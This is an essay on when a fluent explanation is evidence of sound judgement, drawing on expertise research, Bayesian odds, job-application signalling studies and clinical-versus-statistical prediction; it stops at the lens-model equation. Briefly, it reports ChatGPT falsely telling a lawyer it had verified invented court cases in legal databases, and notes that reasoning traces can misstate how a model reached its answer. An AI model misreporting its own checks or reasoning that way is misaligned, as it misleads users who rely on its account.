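# When fluent explanation is evidence of sound judgement in AI and human experts

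## The question and the two schools that studied expert intuition

People usually have to act on an expert's advice before they can check it. A patient cannot repeat a diagnosis and a client cannot rerun a forecast, so they judge the advice largely by the explanation that comes with it, and they tend to trust a clear, assured one. People now judge fluent answers from AI systems in the same way. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s when an expert's judgement deserves trust, and their findings are a good starting point for working out when a good explanation is evidence of a good decision.

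The quality of an expert's explanation sometimes doesn't match the quality of the judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) mention nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not say how they did it. A financial analyst, by contrast, might correctly describe a company's products, rivals and accounts and conclude that its shares are underpriced, only for the shares to do worse than the market. Kahneman and Klein note that analysts may be good at assessing whether a firm will succeed yet have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced. Anyone who ranked the nurse and the analyst by their explanations would trust the wrong one. When is the quality of an explanation evidence of the quality of the decision?

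Answering the question requires scoring judgement, explanation and fluency separately. Judgement here means situational judgement, which is choosing a good action or estimate in a particular case. The nurse's judgement can be scored against the blood test, and the analyst's against the return on the shares over a period named in advance. Neither has to explain the decision for it to be scored. One case is rarely enough, because a good decision can turn out badly, so the score has to cover many cases or use a standard fixed beforehand. An explanation is the set of reasons a judge gives for a decision, in speech or writing, before or after making it. A scorer can check those reasons against the record, for example by looking up whether sales rose as the analyst said. Fluency is how clear, coherent, detailed and assured the explanation is, whether or not it is true. Readers who do not know the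 outcome can rate it, and they could give the same rating if the analyst had invented every fact. The analyst does well on fluency and on the accuracy of the reasons but fails on judgement, while the nurse passes on judgement but gives almost no explanation to score.

### How fire commanders decide

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the research tradition that studies how experienced people decide well in real settings. It has its roots in research on chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out promising moves that weaker players often didn't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which would explain how a good move can come to mind without searching through all the alternatives.

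Klein took this idea to people who have far less time than a chess player. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult or unusual incidents. Each officer told the whole story, then the interviewers built a timeline and asked about all 156 points at which more than one action had been possible. The officers showed any sign of comparing options in fewer than 12 per cent of cases, although Klein had expected them to weigh a pair of options. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer recognised the situation as typical of some kind of fire or rescue and took the usual action for it. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute, and many officers did not feel that they had made a decision.

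These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a commander takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke, the heat and the type of building, and matches them to a familiar type of situation. From the match, the commander knows roughly what to expect next and thinks of one typical course of action. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if it would work, gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that fails, considers the next most typical action.

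In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was dangling face down on the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he pictured the crew turning her over and realized this would endanger all of them. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He next considered another standard device, a looped strap, but it had the same drawbacks and he could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which buckles easily from behind, and ordered one. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two options side by side.

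The belt fits a firefighter in a thick coat. The woman was slender, so she slipped through it and fell into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The recognition-primed model describes how an experienced person quickly reaches a workable option, which may not be the best one. Klein and colleagues wanted to know how commanders decide and did not score the decisions, though they came across some errors of judgement. Their evidence is also what officers remembered, sometimes years later, though the interviewers pressed for signs of deliberate comparison before accepting any other account.

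In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was intensely hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out, although he had no idea what was going on. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a house fire. His decision was excellent even though his explanation for it was worthless.

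### Meehl's question and the illusion of validity

The heuristics and biases tradition (HB) studies systematic errors in intuitive judgement, and it began with research on experts who judged badly. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians who combine the facts about a patient in their heads predict better than a statistical formula does. Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with putting that question at the centre of applied psychology. In almost all the studies Meehl could find, the formula predicted better.

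Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight candidates, strangers to one another and stripped of rank, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and felt they were seeing each man's character. Their observations usually converged on a clear picture, so they made equally clear forecasts, such as that a candidate would be a star or would never make it. Every few months the training school reported how the candidates had done, and the forecasts turned out to be little better than guesses.

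Kahneman was struck by how little this news changed. The next day another group arrived, and the assessors saw leaders and failures as vividly as before. He called this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgement that persists even when the judge knows that such judgements do not predict anything. He thinks the assessors had unknowingly replaced a hard question, how a man would perform over months of training and in combat, with an easy one, how he had behaved for an hour at a wall. Their story about each candidate was coherent, but it left out nearly everything that would matter later.

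NDM and HB also hold experts to different standards, which accounts for some of their apparent conflict. NDM researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, backed by a history of success, and use the best practitioners as the standard. HB researchers prefer to compare a professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. Experienced clinicians can outperform novices but still do worse than the model, in which case NDM will call them experts and HB will call them flawed. The HB standard is harder to meet, but it can only be applied where someone can write down the variables and measure the outcome, which is rarely possible in firefighting.

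### The conditions Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman and Klein spent several years on their joint paper. They expected to disagree, but found they could both accept Simon's account of skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the person access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. If that is right, intuition can be skilled only where there are reliable cues to recognise and the person has had a chance to learn them.

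The requirement for reliable cues concerns the environment's validity, which is how stable the relation is between observable cues and what happens next, or the results of possible actions. A burning building probably gives off signs before it collapses, even if nobody has yet listed them. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as high-validity because players can learn which bets are better, although any one of those bets may lose.

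The chance to learn means prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. A child needs only a modest number of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats, while estimates for chess masters run to 10,000 hours. The quality of feedback can differ within a profession. Kahneman notes that anaesthesiologists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists, because they find out about their mistakes more quickly and clearly. Talent also matters, so meeting both conditions makes skill possible but does not guarantee it.

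Some environments have effectively zero validity. Kahneman and Klein's examples are predicting the future price of individual stocks and making long-term political forecasts. They argue that any public information able to predict a stock's price would already have moved it. Practice cannot help in these environments because there is nothing to learn. Kahneman once tested this using the investment results of about 25 advisers over eight years, provided by a firm that advised wealthy clients. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same names should have stayed near the top from year to year. Kahneman correlated the rankings for all 28 pairs of years, and the average correlation was .01. The firm paid bonuses on those results, and both the advisers and their superiors believed that the work took skill. The figures cover only returns, not how well the advisers explained their portfolios,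 but they show that a whole firm of professionals can work at a task for years and believe in a skill that does not show up in their results.

In a wicked environment, feedback is misleading, so people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the standard example, from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, and felt the tongues of one patient after another. The predictions were always correct because, as Kahneman and Klein explain, the physician did not wash between patients and was giving them typhoid.

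This physician had years of practice and prompt feedback, and every case confirmed the theory. The physician could have explained the method sincerely and in detail, and pointed to a perfect record. Hogarth (2002) warns in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that people can learn to be confident in quite inaccurate responses when feedback is missing or misleading.

Less dramatic versions are common. Hogarth and colleagues ask how well the setting in which a person learned matches the setting in which they now have to predict. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants above a cut-off on some test never sees how the rejected ones would have done. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, but the manager will credit the test. More years of experience do not fix the problem, because the evidence is incomplete in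 the same way each year.

### Uneven skill and unreliable confidence

Even in a favourable profession, the conditions may hold for some tasks and fail for others. Kahneman and Klein call the result fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some tasks and none at others, and they believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as money owed to a firm, but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. People who analyse companies, patients or foreign conflicts often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous.

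It is hard for a listener to tell where an expert's skill ends, and the expert may not know either. The financial analyst does know the company, and that knowledge supplies the vocabulary and detail to explain why the shares are cheap. But nothing in the explanation shows which parts go beyond the analyst's skill.

Kahneman and Klein find no subjective sign, including confidence, that lets people tell a correct intuition from one produced by a crude mental shortcut. Confidence depends heavily on the consistency of the available information and much less on its quality. Several weak reports that repeat one another can therefore make an expert very confident. That expert will speak too assertively, and Kahneman and Klein add that listeners will probably believe more than they should.

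Klein sees a partial exception. The experts he has studied, such as weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, typically refuse to answer questions outside their competence and know who could answer them better. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. In professions like these, an expert's confidence or refusal to answer may therefore be informative. But a listener has to know about the profession's feedback before relying on either, so the same two conditions still matter.

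Their rule is therefore that the safe way to estimate the accuracy of a judgement, one's own or anybody else's, is to examine the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning its regularities, both of which can be done without listening to the judge.

The rule is clear at the extremes but open to dispute in between. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are well above the hopeless cases, so executives' intuitions are worth hearing. Kahneman was warier of intuition when a problem is unique or nearly so, and wanted to delay using it until the facts had been gathered. The 2009 paper does not settle this disagreement, and it has no scale for placing decisions such as a merger or a product launch between the extremes.

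### From intuitions to explanations

Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuitions, judgements that come to mind without immediate justification. Their conclusion does not necessarily apply to explanations, which are deliberately put into words.

If confidence comes mostly from a coherent story, then an explanation is often that same story spoken aloud, and its coherence and assurance deserve no more trust than the confidence itself. The story may also omit what influenced the judgement. In experiments on anchoring, researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000, before asking everyone to estimate the average price. The choice of number can be expected to shift the estimates by about $35,000, yet people confidently deny that it affected them.

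Unlike a feeling, an explanation can contain steps that a listener can check. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, and about half of the students tested at places like MIT and Harvard gave that answer. Someone who replies that the ball costs 5 cents, because $1.05 and $0.05 make $1.10, has given an excellent reason to accept the answer, even if they stammer through it. In the analyst's case, a listener can check the facts about the company but not the step from a good company to a cheap share, which is the step that fails.

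Explaining is also a skill that people learn from feedback. A speaker can see within seconds whether an audience follows and agrees, but may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that speaker has ample opportunity to become good at convincing people but little to become good at forecasting. This is an inference from their paper, which did not test explanations, but it fits Klein's remark to McKinsey Quarterly that by the time executives reach high positions, they are good at making others confident in their judgement, even when that judgement has no strong basis.

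The inference matters for language models because they learn to explain and to decide from several kinds of feedback. Training begins with imitation. The model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next one more probable. This teaches the model facts and methods, along with how experts sound. In preference training, raters compare answers and the program adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer, so the feedback is an opinion of the written answer. In outcome training, the model attempts a problem many times, and the program reinforces the attempts that pass an objective check, such as running a test suite or matching a known answer. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text produced while working towards an answer, and later words in the trace and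 the answer depend on the earlier ones. When outcome training rewards only the final result, a trace that misstates how the model reached a correct answer receives the same reward as an accurate one.

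## How to put a number on what an explanation is worth

A good explanation is evidence of sound judgement only to the extent that sound judges are more likely than unsound ones to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

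odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a judge is sound, meaning right about this kind of case often enough to be worth following, and the evidence is a good explanation, meaning one the listener finds clear and convincing. The ratio is then the share of sound judges who explain well divided by the share of unsound judges who do. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from the explanation about whether the judge is sound.

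### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A client thinks an adviser is as likely to be sound as unsound. Sound advisers explain well 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 40 per cent of the time. A good explanation therefore multiplies the odds that the adviser is sound by 90/40, or 2.25. The odds rise from even to 2.25 to 1, which is a 69 per cent chance. Sound advisers explain badly 10 per cent of the time and unsound ones 60 per cent of the time, so a bad explanation multiplies the odds by 10/60. The odds fall from even to 1 to 6, which is a 14 per cent chance.

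Now suppose that unsound advisers improve, perhaps with a writing tool, and explain fluently 85 per cent of the time, while the rate for sound advisers stays the same.

| How often unsound advisers explain well | Chance the adviser is sound after a good explanation | Chance after a poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |

The client may hear the same words in both cases, but they are much weaker evidence in the second. Even a listener who studies an explanation closely cannot tell what it is worth without some idea of how well unsound advisers explain. Sound advisers cannot explain well more than 100 per cent of the time, so if unsound ones do so 40 per cent of the time, a good explanation can multiply the odds that an adviser is sound by at most 2.5. If unsound advisers do so 85 per cent of the time, the limit is about 1.2.

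A poor explanation can be stronger evidence than a good one. In the top row, a poor explanation divides the odds that the adviser is sound by six, while a good one only slightly more than doubles them, because many unsound advisers explain well but few sound ones explain badly. This depends on the profession, and it would not hold for the neonatal nurses who detected infections without being able to say how. If only 20 per cent of sound nurses and 15 per cent of unsound ones could explain a suspicion well, a poor explanation would lower the chance that a nurse is sound only from 50 to 48 per cent.

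The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Kahneman and Klein give strong reasons to doubt that anyone can pick individual stocks well, so a client might start with a 5 per cent chance that a stock-picker is sound. A good explanation with a ratio of 2.25 raises that to 11 per cent, which is still too low to justify relying on the stock-picker. The client would have done better to ask first whether the skill can be learned at all.

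Someone reading an AI model's answer usually wants to know whether that particular answer is right, so the comparison is between answers from the same model. The relevant ratio is the share of the model's right answers that come with a good explanation, divided by the share of its wrong answers that do. Estimating either kind of ratio requires a set of cases with known answers.

### Why unsound judges might explain badly

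In the theory of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, a signal separates able people from less able ones when the able can produce it more easily. Everyone could improve their chances by putting more work into the signal, but only the able find it worth the effort. If a signal is equally hard for everyone to produce, however hard that is, the people who send it need not be any abler than the people who don't.

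Explanations have often been evidence of understanding because someone who understands a case can explain it with little extra effort, while someone who doesn't has to research it or make something up, and then defend it when questioned. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) describes a common strategy in which a reader notices that an account of high-energy physics is written the way a physicist would write it, and takes that as some reason to believe it. Magnus argues that such strategies do not readily carry over to chatbots. Signalling theory suggests this is because a person usually has to spend years among physicists to sound like one, whereas a language model learns the style in training and can use it as easily in a wrong answer as in a right one. The model may still be very good at physics, but its style is a poor guide to which of its answers to believe.

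The best evidence of what happens when good text becomes easy to produce comes from job applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work. These are pitches rather than explanations of decisions, but employers also read them to judge an ability they cannot see. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to the job post. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring one standard deviation above the average improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the platform's own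 AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used more than five million applications to study the introduction of that tool in April 2023. The workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most from it. As in the second row of the worked example, the unsound caught up and the signal weakened. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so workers who still wrote every letter themselves lost much of the benefit of tailoring.

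It is less clear how much harm this does. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no information, and found that employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues studied what happened after the tool arrived and found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Who gets hired could have changed without affecting those totals, but the findings are a reason not to treat the simulated losses as observed ones.

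Something similar may be happening in research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more complex writing goes with better peer-review outcomes in manuscripts written without a language model, but with worse outcomes in manuscripts written with one. If that is right, complex prose in an AI-assisted paper has a likelihood ratio below 1 and is a reason to doubt the work. But merit is measured here by reviewers' opinions, and some reviewers may simply have come to dislike the style. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds no sign that AI has diluted scientific language, and if anything papers have come to sound more scientific over time. Both findings can be true, because papers can all read well while the quality of the writing becomes weaker evidence of the quality of the work.

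Language models make it easier to sound right without making it easier to be right, and readers can still tell the difference where they can check the claims. Nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement, with or without a language model, and few people can make a long series of difficult predictions that come true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of sound judges and 2 per cent of unsound ones can give an argument that survives a careful check. The ratio is then 30, so an argument that survives raises the chance that its author is a sound judge from 50 per cent to 97 per cent. This holds only if the reader does the check and it covers the step the conclusion depends on.

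Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. When the same worker spent longer editing a draft, the chance of an offer rose by about two-thirds of the average offer rate for each standard deviation of editing time. The editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have edited more when a job suited them. Either way, the part of the letter that still took work seems to have kept some value.

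### Goldman's novice and two experts

Often the listener cannot check the step that matters. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which one to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can help a novice. In one, direct argumentative justification, the novice gains good reason to believe the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. Someone who checks the sum in the bat-and-ball puzzle has this kind of justification, so it no longer matters who gave the answer. This is difficult when a novice is choosing between real experts, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot tell whether they are true.

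In indirect argumentative justification, the novice infers which expert knows more from how each performs in the argument. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every point the other makes, and the other never answers back, Goldman thinks this is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise, even when the novice can't assess the rebuttals. He has much less faith in quick and smooth replies. They may show that an expert has already thought through the objections, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

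Arguments are only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. The novice can also look at:

- whether other experts agree,
- how people qualified to rate the experts have rated them, including through credentials,
- whether either expert has an interest or a bias,
- the experts' track records.

Interests are often the easiest of these to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, but if almost none of a company's reports are unfavourable, the reader learns little when the next one isn't either.

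Agreement is harder to use, because experts often get their opinions from one another. In Goldman's analysis, the likelihood ratio for two agreeing experts is the ratio for the first expert's opinion multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is how likely the other expert is to agree if the opinion is true, divided by how likely they are to agree if it is false. If they are equally likely to agree either way, the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. This is true of a guru's blind follower, and also of someone who follows the guru only 40 per cent of the time but does so regardless of the truth. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman relies on a general principle about non-independent opinions that is not always true, and that his formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic still holds in the special case where the second opinion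 is insensitive to the truth.

Magnus describes a 2023 case that comes close to this. A court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. Without such a check, the reply could add little to the original answer.

Other philosophers doubt that novices can use Goldman's list when they most need it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that well-prepared debaters will always outshine genuine experts who don't debate well. He thinks the other kinds of evidence on the list have a similar problem. For example, to tell whether scientists agree independently or are just deferring to one another, people have to know how much deference is normal in the field, which takes expertise.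 On his view, people can use the list to extend trust they already have to new sources, but it won't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

In *Experts*, a later paper with the same main title as Goldman's, Grundmann raises a dilemma for judging experts by how they argue. Novices can see who raises more objections and answers faster, but a quack may do as well as an expert on that test. A test of who raises good objections would be more reliable, but novices couldn't apply it. Grundmann recommends that they rely on scientific consensus unless there are signs that the science is working badly.

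*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports an experiment close to Goldman's problem. Participants had 60 seconds to answer a two-choice maths problem, and won 50 cents if they were right or lost 50 cents if they were wrong. Before answering, they heard from two other participants who had seen the solution. One of these "experts" earned money for each person who got the problem right, and the other for each person who got it wrong. Everyone knew about these incentives, but the people answering didn't know which expert had which. In some rounds the experts just named an answer. In others they exchanged up to three rounds of reasons and rebuttals, and the participants read a transcript. The table gives estimated average earnings per problem.

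| What participants had to go on | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Experts' answers only | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Experts' answers and reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Answers only, with a $1 fine for lying | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Answers only, with every false one corrected | $0.45 | $0.38 |

Reasons helped a great deal on easy problems, where many people could spot a bad reason. On difficult problems, they added nothing to the bare answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too hard to follow, or that the debate turned into accusations of lying. In Goldman's terms, only direct justification worked, not indirect justification. People with weaker maths scores gained from reasons overall, earning 27 cents a problem instead of 7. But on difficult problems, a small fine for lying was worth far more than a debate. The setting is harsher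 than most, since one expert was always paid to mislead and people couldn't judge anyone's manner from a written transcript.

### What an explanation adds to a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can conclude that the person knows something, even without understanding how they know it.

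A track record is stronger evidence of expertise the less likely a guesser is to match it. If a sound forecaster gets yes-or-no questions right 90 per cent of the time and a guesser 50 per cent, the forecaster is only 1.8 times as likely to get one question right, but about 19 times as likely to get five unrelated questions right in a row. Goldman points out that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, and that even a few successes on such questions are hard to attribute to luck. To judge a record, the listener also has to see the failures.

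A good explanation usually adds less once a listener knows the adviser's track record. Suppose there are 100 sound and 100 unsound advisers and, as before, 90 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones explain well. If 80 of the sound advisers and 10 of the unsound ones have a strong record, an adviser with a strong record has an 89 per cent chance of being sound before explaining anything. Suppose also that 74 of those 80 sound advisers and 8 of those 10 unsound ones explain well. A good explanation then raises the chance that the adviser is sound from 89 to 90 per cent, compared with a rise from 50 to 69 per cent when the listener doesn't know the record.

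Part of the difference is that a strong record leaves little doubt to remove. Even with the full ratio of 2.25, the explanation would have raised the chance to only 95 per cent. The rest comes from overlap between the explanation and the record. Whatever makes an adviser explain well, such as training, may also have helped to produce the record, so the explanation partly repeats what the client already knows. Among advisers with strong records, the explanation's ratio is only about 1.16. The calculation is the same as for two experts who agree, with the record in place of the first expert.

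An explanation is worth more when the track record is thin or covers a different task. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The customer can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing, so a long list of successful repairs is weak evidence that the mechanic's advice is good. An explanation the customer can check, such as a measurement of how worn the old pads are, would help. A track record also shows only average performance, while an explanation can reveal that the expert or AI has misread a fact in the case at hand. Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and that developers keep changing the system. A record from last year may therefore be for a model that no longer exists.

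Before language models, employers on Freelancer.com could learn a lot about a worker's ability from the application that they could not learn from the worker's reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, while the correlation between ability and a well-tailored application was 0.55. Cui and colleagues found that after the AI tool arrived, the correlation between reputation and hearing back from an employer rose by 22 per cent. Employers were relying more on reputation because applications had lost their value as evidence of ability, which may make it harder for newcomers with no record to get started.

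## Checking whether a human expert could have learned the skill

A client who has no track record to look at can still check whether an adviser had any chance to learn the task. Put as questions about a particular expert, the two conditions from Kahneman and Klein become:

1. Are there cues that predict the outcome?
2. Does the expert find out what happened?
3. How soon, and how clearly?
4. How many comparable cases has the expert dealt with?
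5. Is the present case of the kind the expert practised on?

The first thing to check is whether there are good cues, because an expert can't learn the skill without them. Even where there are good cues, many experts see only some of their outcomes. An emergency room doctor sees whether a patient stabilises that night but may never hear how the patient is a year later. A shop manager with 20 coats left at the end of winter knows the order was 20 too many, but one who sold out knows only that the order was too small, not by how much. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they have training in supply chains and an incentive to be accurate.

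Weather forecasters can learn from experience much more easily, because they state the chance of rain, find out within a day whether it rained, and repeat this for years. In one study, when forecasters put the chance at 90 per cent, it rained 90 per cent of the time. But years of service are a poor measure of practice. Someone who plays tennis against beginners for 10,000 hours stops improving long before the end, and so does a doctor who sees only simple cases.

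### A fire commander, an auditor and a stock analyst

The table gives rough answers for three professions. Auditors have two columns because they both check whether customers will pay what they owe and look for signs of fraud.

| | Fire commander at a house fire | Auditor checking money owed | Auditor looking for fraud | Analyst predicting a share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there predictive cues? | Yes, such as heat and noise | Yes, such as late payments | Some, but the culprits hide them | Almost none that the price doesn't already reflect |
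| Does the expert see the outcome? | Yes | Usually | Only if someone uncovers the fraud | Yes |
| How soon and how clearly? | Within minutes, clearly | Within months, clearly | Often years later, if ever | Daily, clearly |
| How many comparable cases? | Many | Many | Few | Many |
| Is this case of a practised kind? | Usually | Usually | Often not | Usually |

The fire commander does well throughout when the fire is ordinary. Kahneman and Klein's counterexample is a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. A commander with 25 years of house fires has had no opportunity to learn how that building will behave, but may sound just as confident giving orders there.

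The results of the auditor's two tasks often appear in the same report, under the same signature. Kahneman and Klein's only evidence that auditors are better at the first task is a personal communication from the psychologist James Shanteau. The reasons in the table are inferences from how the work is done. Research on auditors suggests that experience in general is too crude a measure. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, notes that earlier studies of experience had mixed results, possibly because they ignored what knowledge each task needs and when auditors normally acquire it. A client would learn more from asking how many frauds an auditor has dealt with than from asking how many years they have spent in the profession.

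Stock analysts get better feedback than almost anyone, with clear numbers every trading day, but they can't learn to predict price changes because they lack reliable cues. They can learn the closely related task of estimating what a share is worth now. Larrick and Feiler point out that analysts largely agree on these values, and that a fairly simple rule based on a company's earnings gives the best estimate. Similarly, sports experts can estimate the margin by which a football team will win but can't say which teams will beat the estimate. When an analyst says that a share is worth $50 and will reach $60 by spring, they could have learned to make the first judgement but not the second.

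Good answers to all five questions show only that a person could have learned, and people sometimes don't. The textbook chapter *Expertise* describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991) in which 72 MBA students made 20 offers for a company whose value they didn't know. The owner knew the value and sold only if the offer was at least that high. Bidding looked attractive because the company was worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than to the owner, but under the owner's rule, most accepted offers were higher than the company's value to the buyer. The students saw the result after every offer and generally lost money. Only five worked out that the best offer was zero.

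### Which professions show skill

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared professions where researchers had found real expertise with professions where experienced people did poorly. The first group included astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants, grain inspectors, livestock judges and insurance analysts. The second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both.

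Most people in the first group judge things, and most in the second predict what other people will do. Shanteau thought this explained why psychologists had reached such different conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied fields such as physics, and each side had generalised from its own sample. Shanteau's list of conditions that favour skill also included predictable outcomes, repeated tasks, good feedback and problems that can be split into parts.

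These conditions tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which one matters. Human behaviour is hard to predict, and the people who predict it also get poor feedback. Admissions officers and recruiters typically don't see how their choices turn out, and judges don't quickly learn what happens to the people they parole. The lists also come from the same review as the explanation for them, so they illustrate that explanation more than they test it.

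Written explanations can be a misleading guide to an expert's judgement. Court judges and intelligence analysts routinely write out their reasons, often at length and to a high professional standard, whereas a grain inspector may only have to record a grade. Anyone who compared the three by their written reasons would probably rank the grain inspector last.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

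Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with formulas covered about 20 studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended it to 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

The clinicians had some skill, since they matched the formula in nearly half the studies. Kahneman and Klein point out that none of these studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. In their view, formulas do better than clinicians where cues are weak, because statistics can detect weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. The clinicians were working in environments where they could learn only a little.

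Consistency matters a surprising amount. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each patient, and rated how psychotic the patient was likely to be. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He fitted these copies to the ratings alone, without using the true diagnoses.

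Even so, 86 per cent of the copies predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. Most copies also did better on patients who hadn't been used to build them. The figure was still 86 per cent when Goldberg built the copies from half the patients and tested them on the other half, and it was 72 per cent when he built them from a tenth of the patients.

An equation from this line of research, known as the lens model, shows where the gain comes from. Slightly simplified, it is:

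accuracy = match × predictability × consistency + a term for anything else the judge picks up

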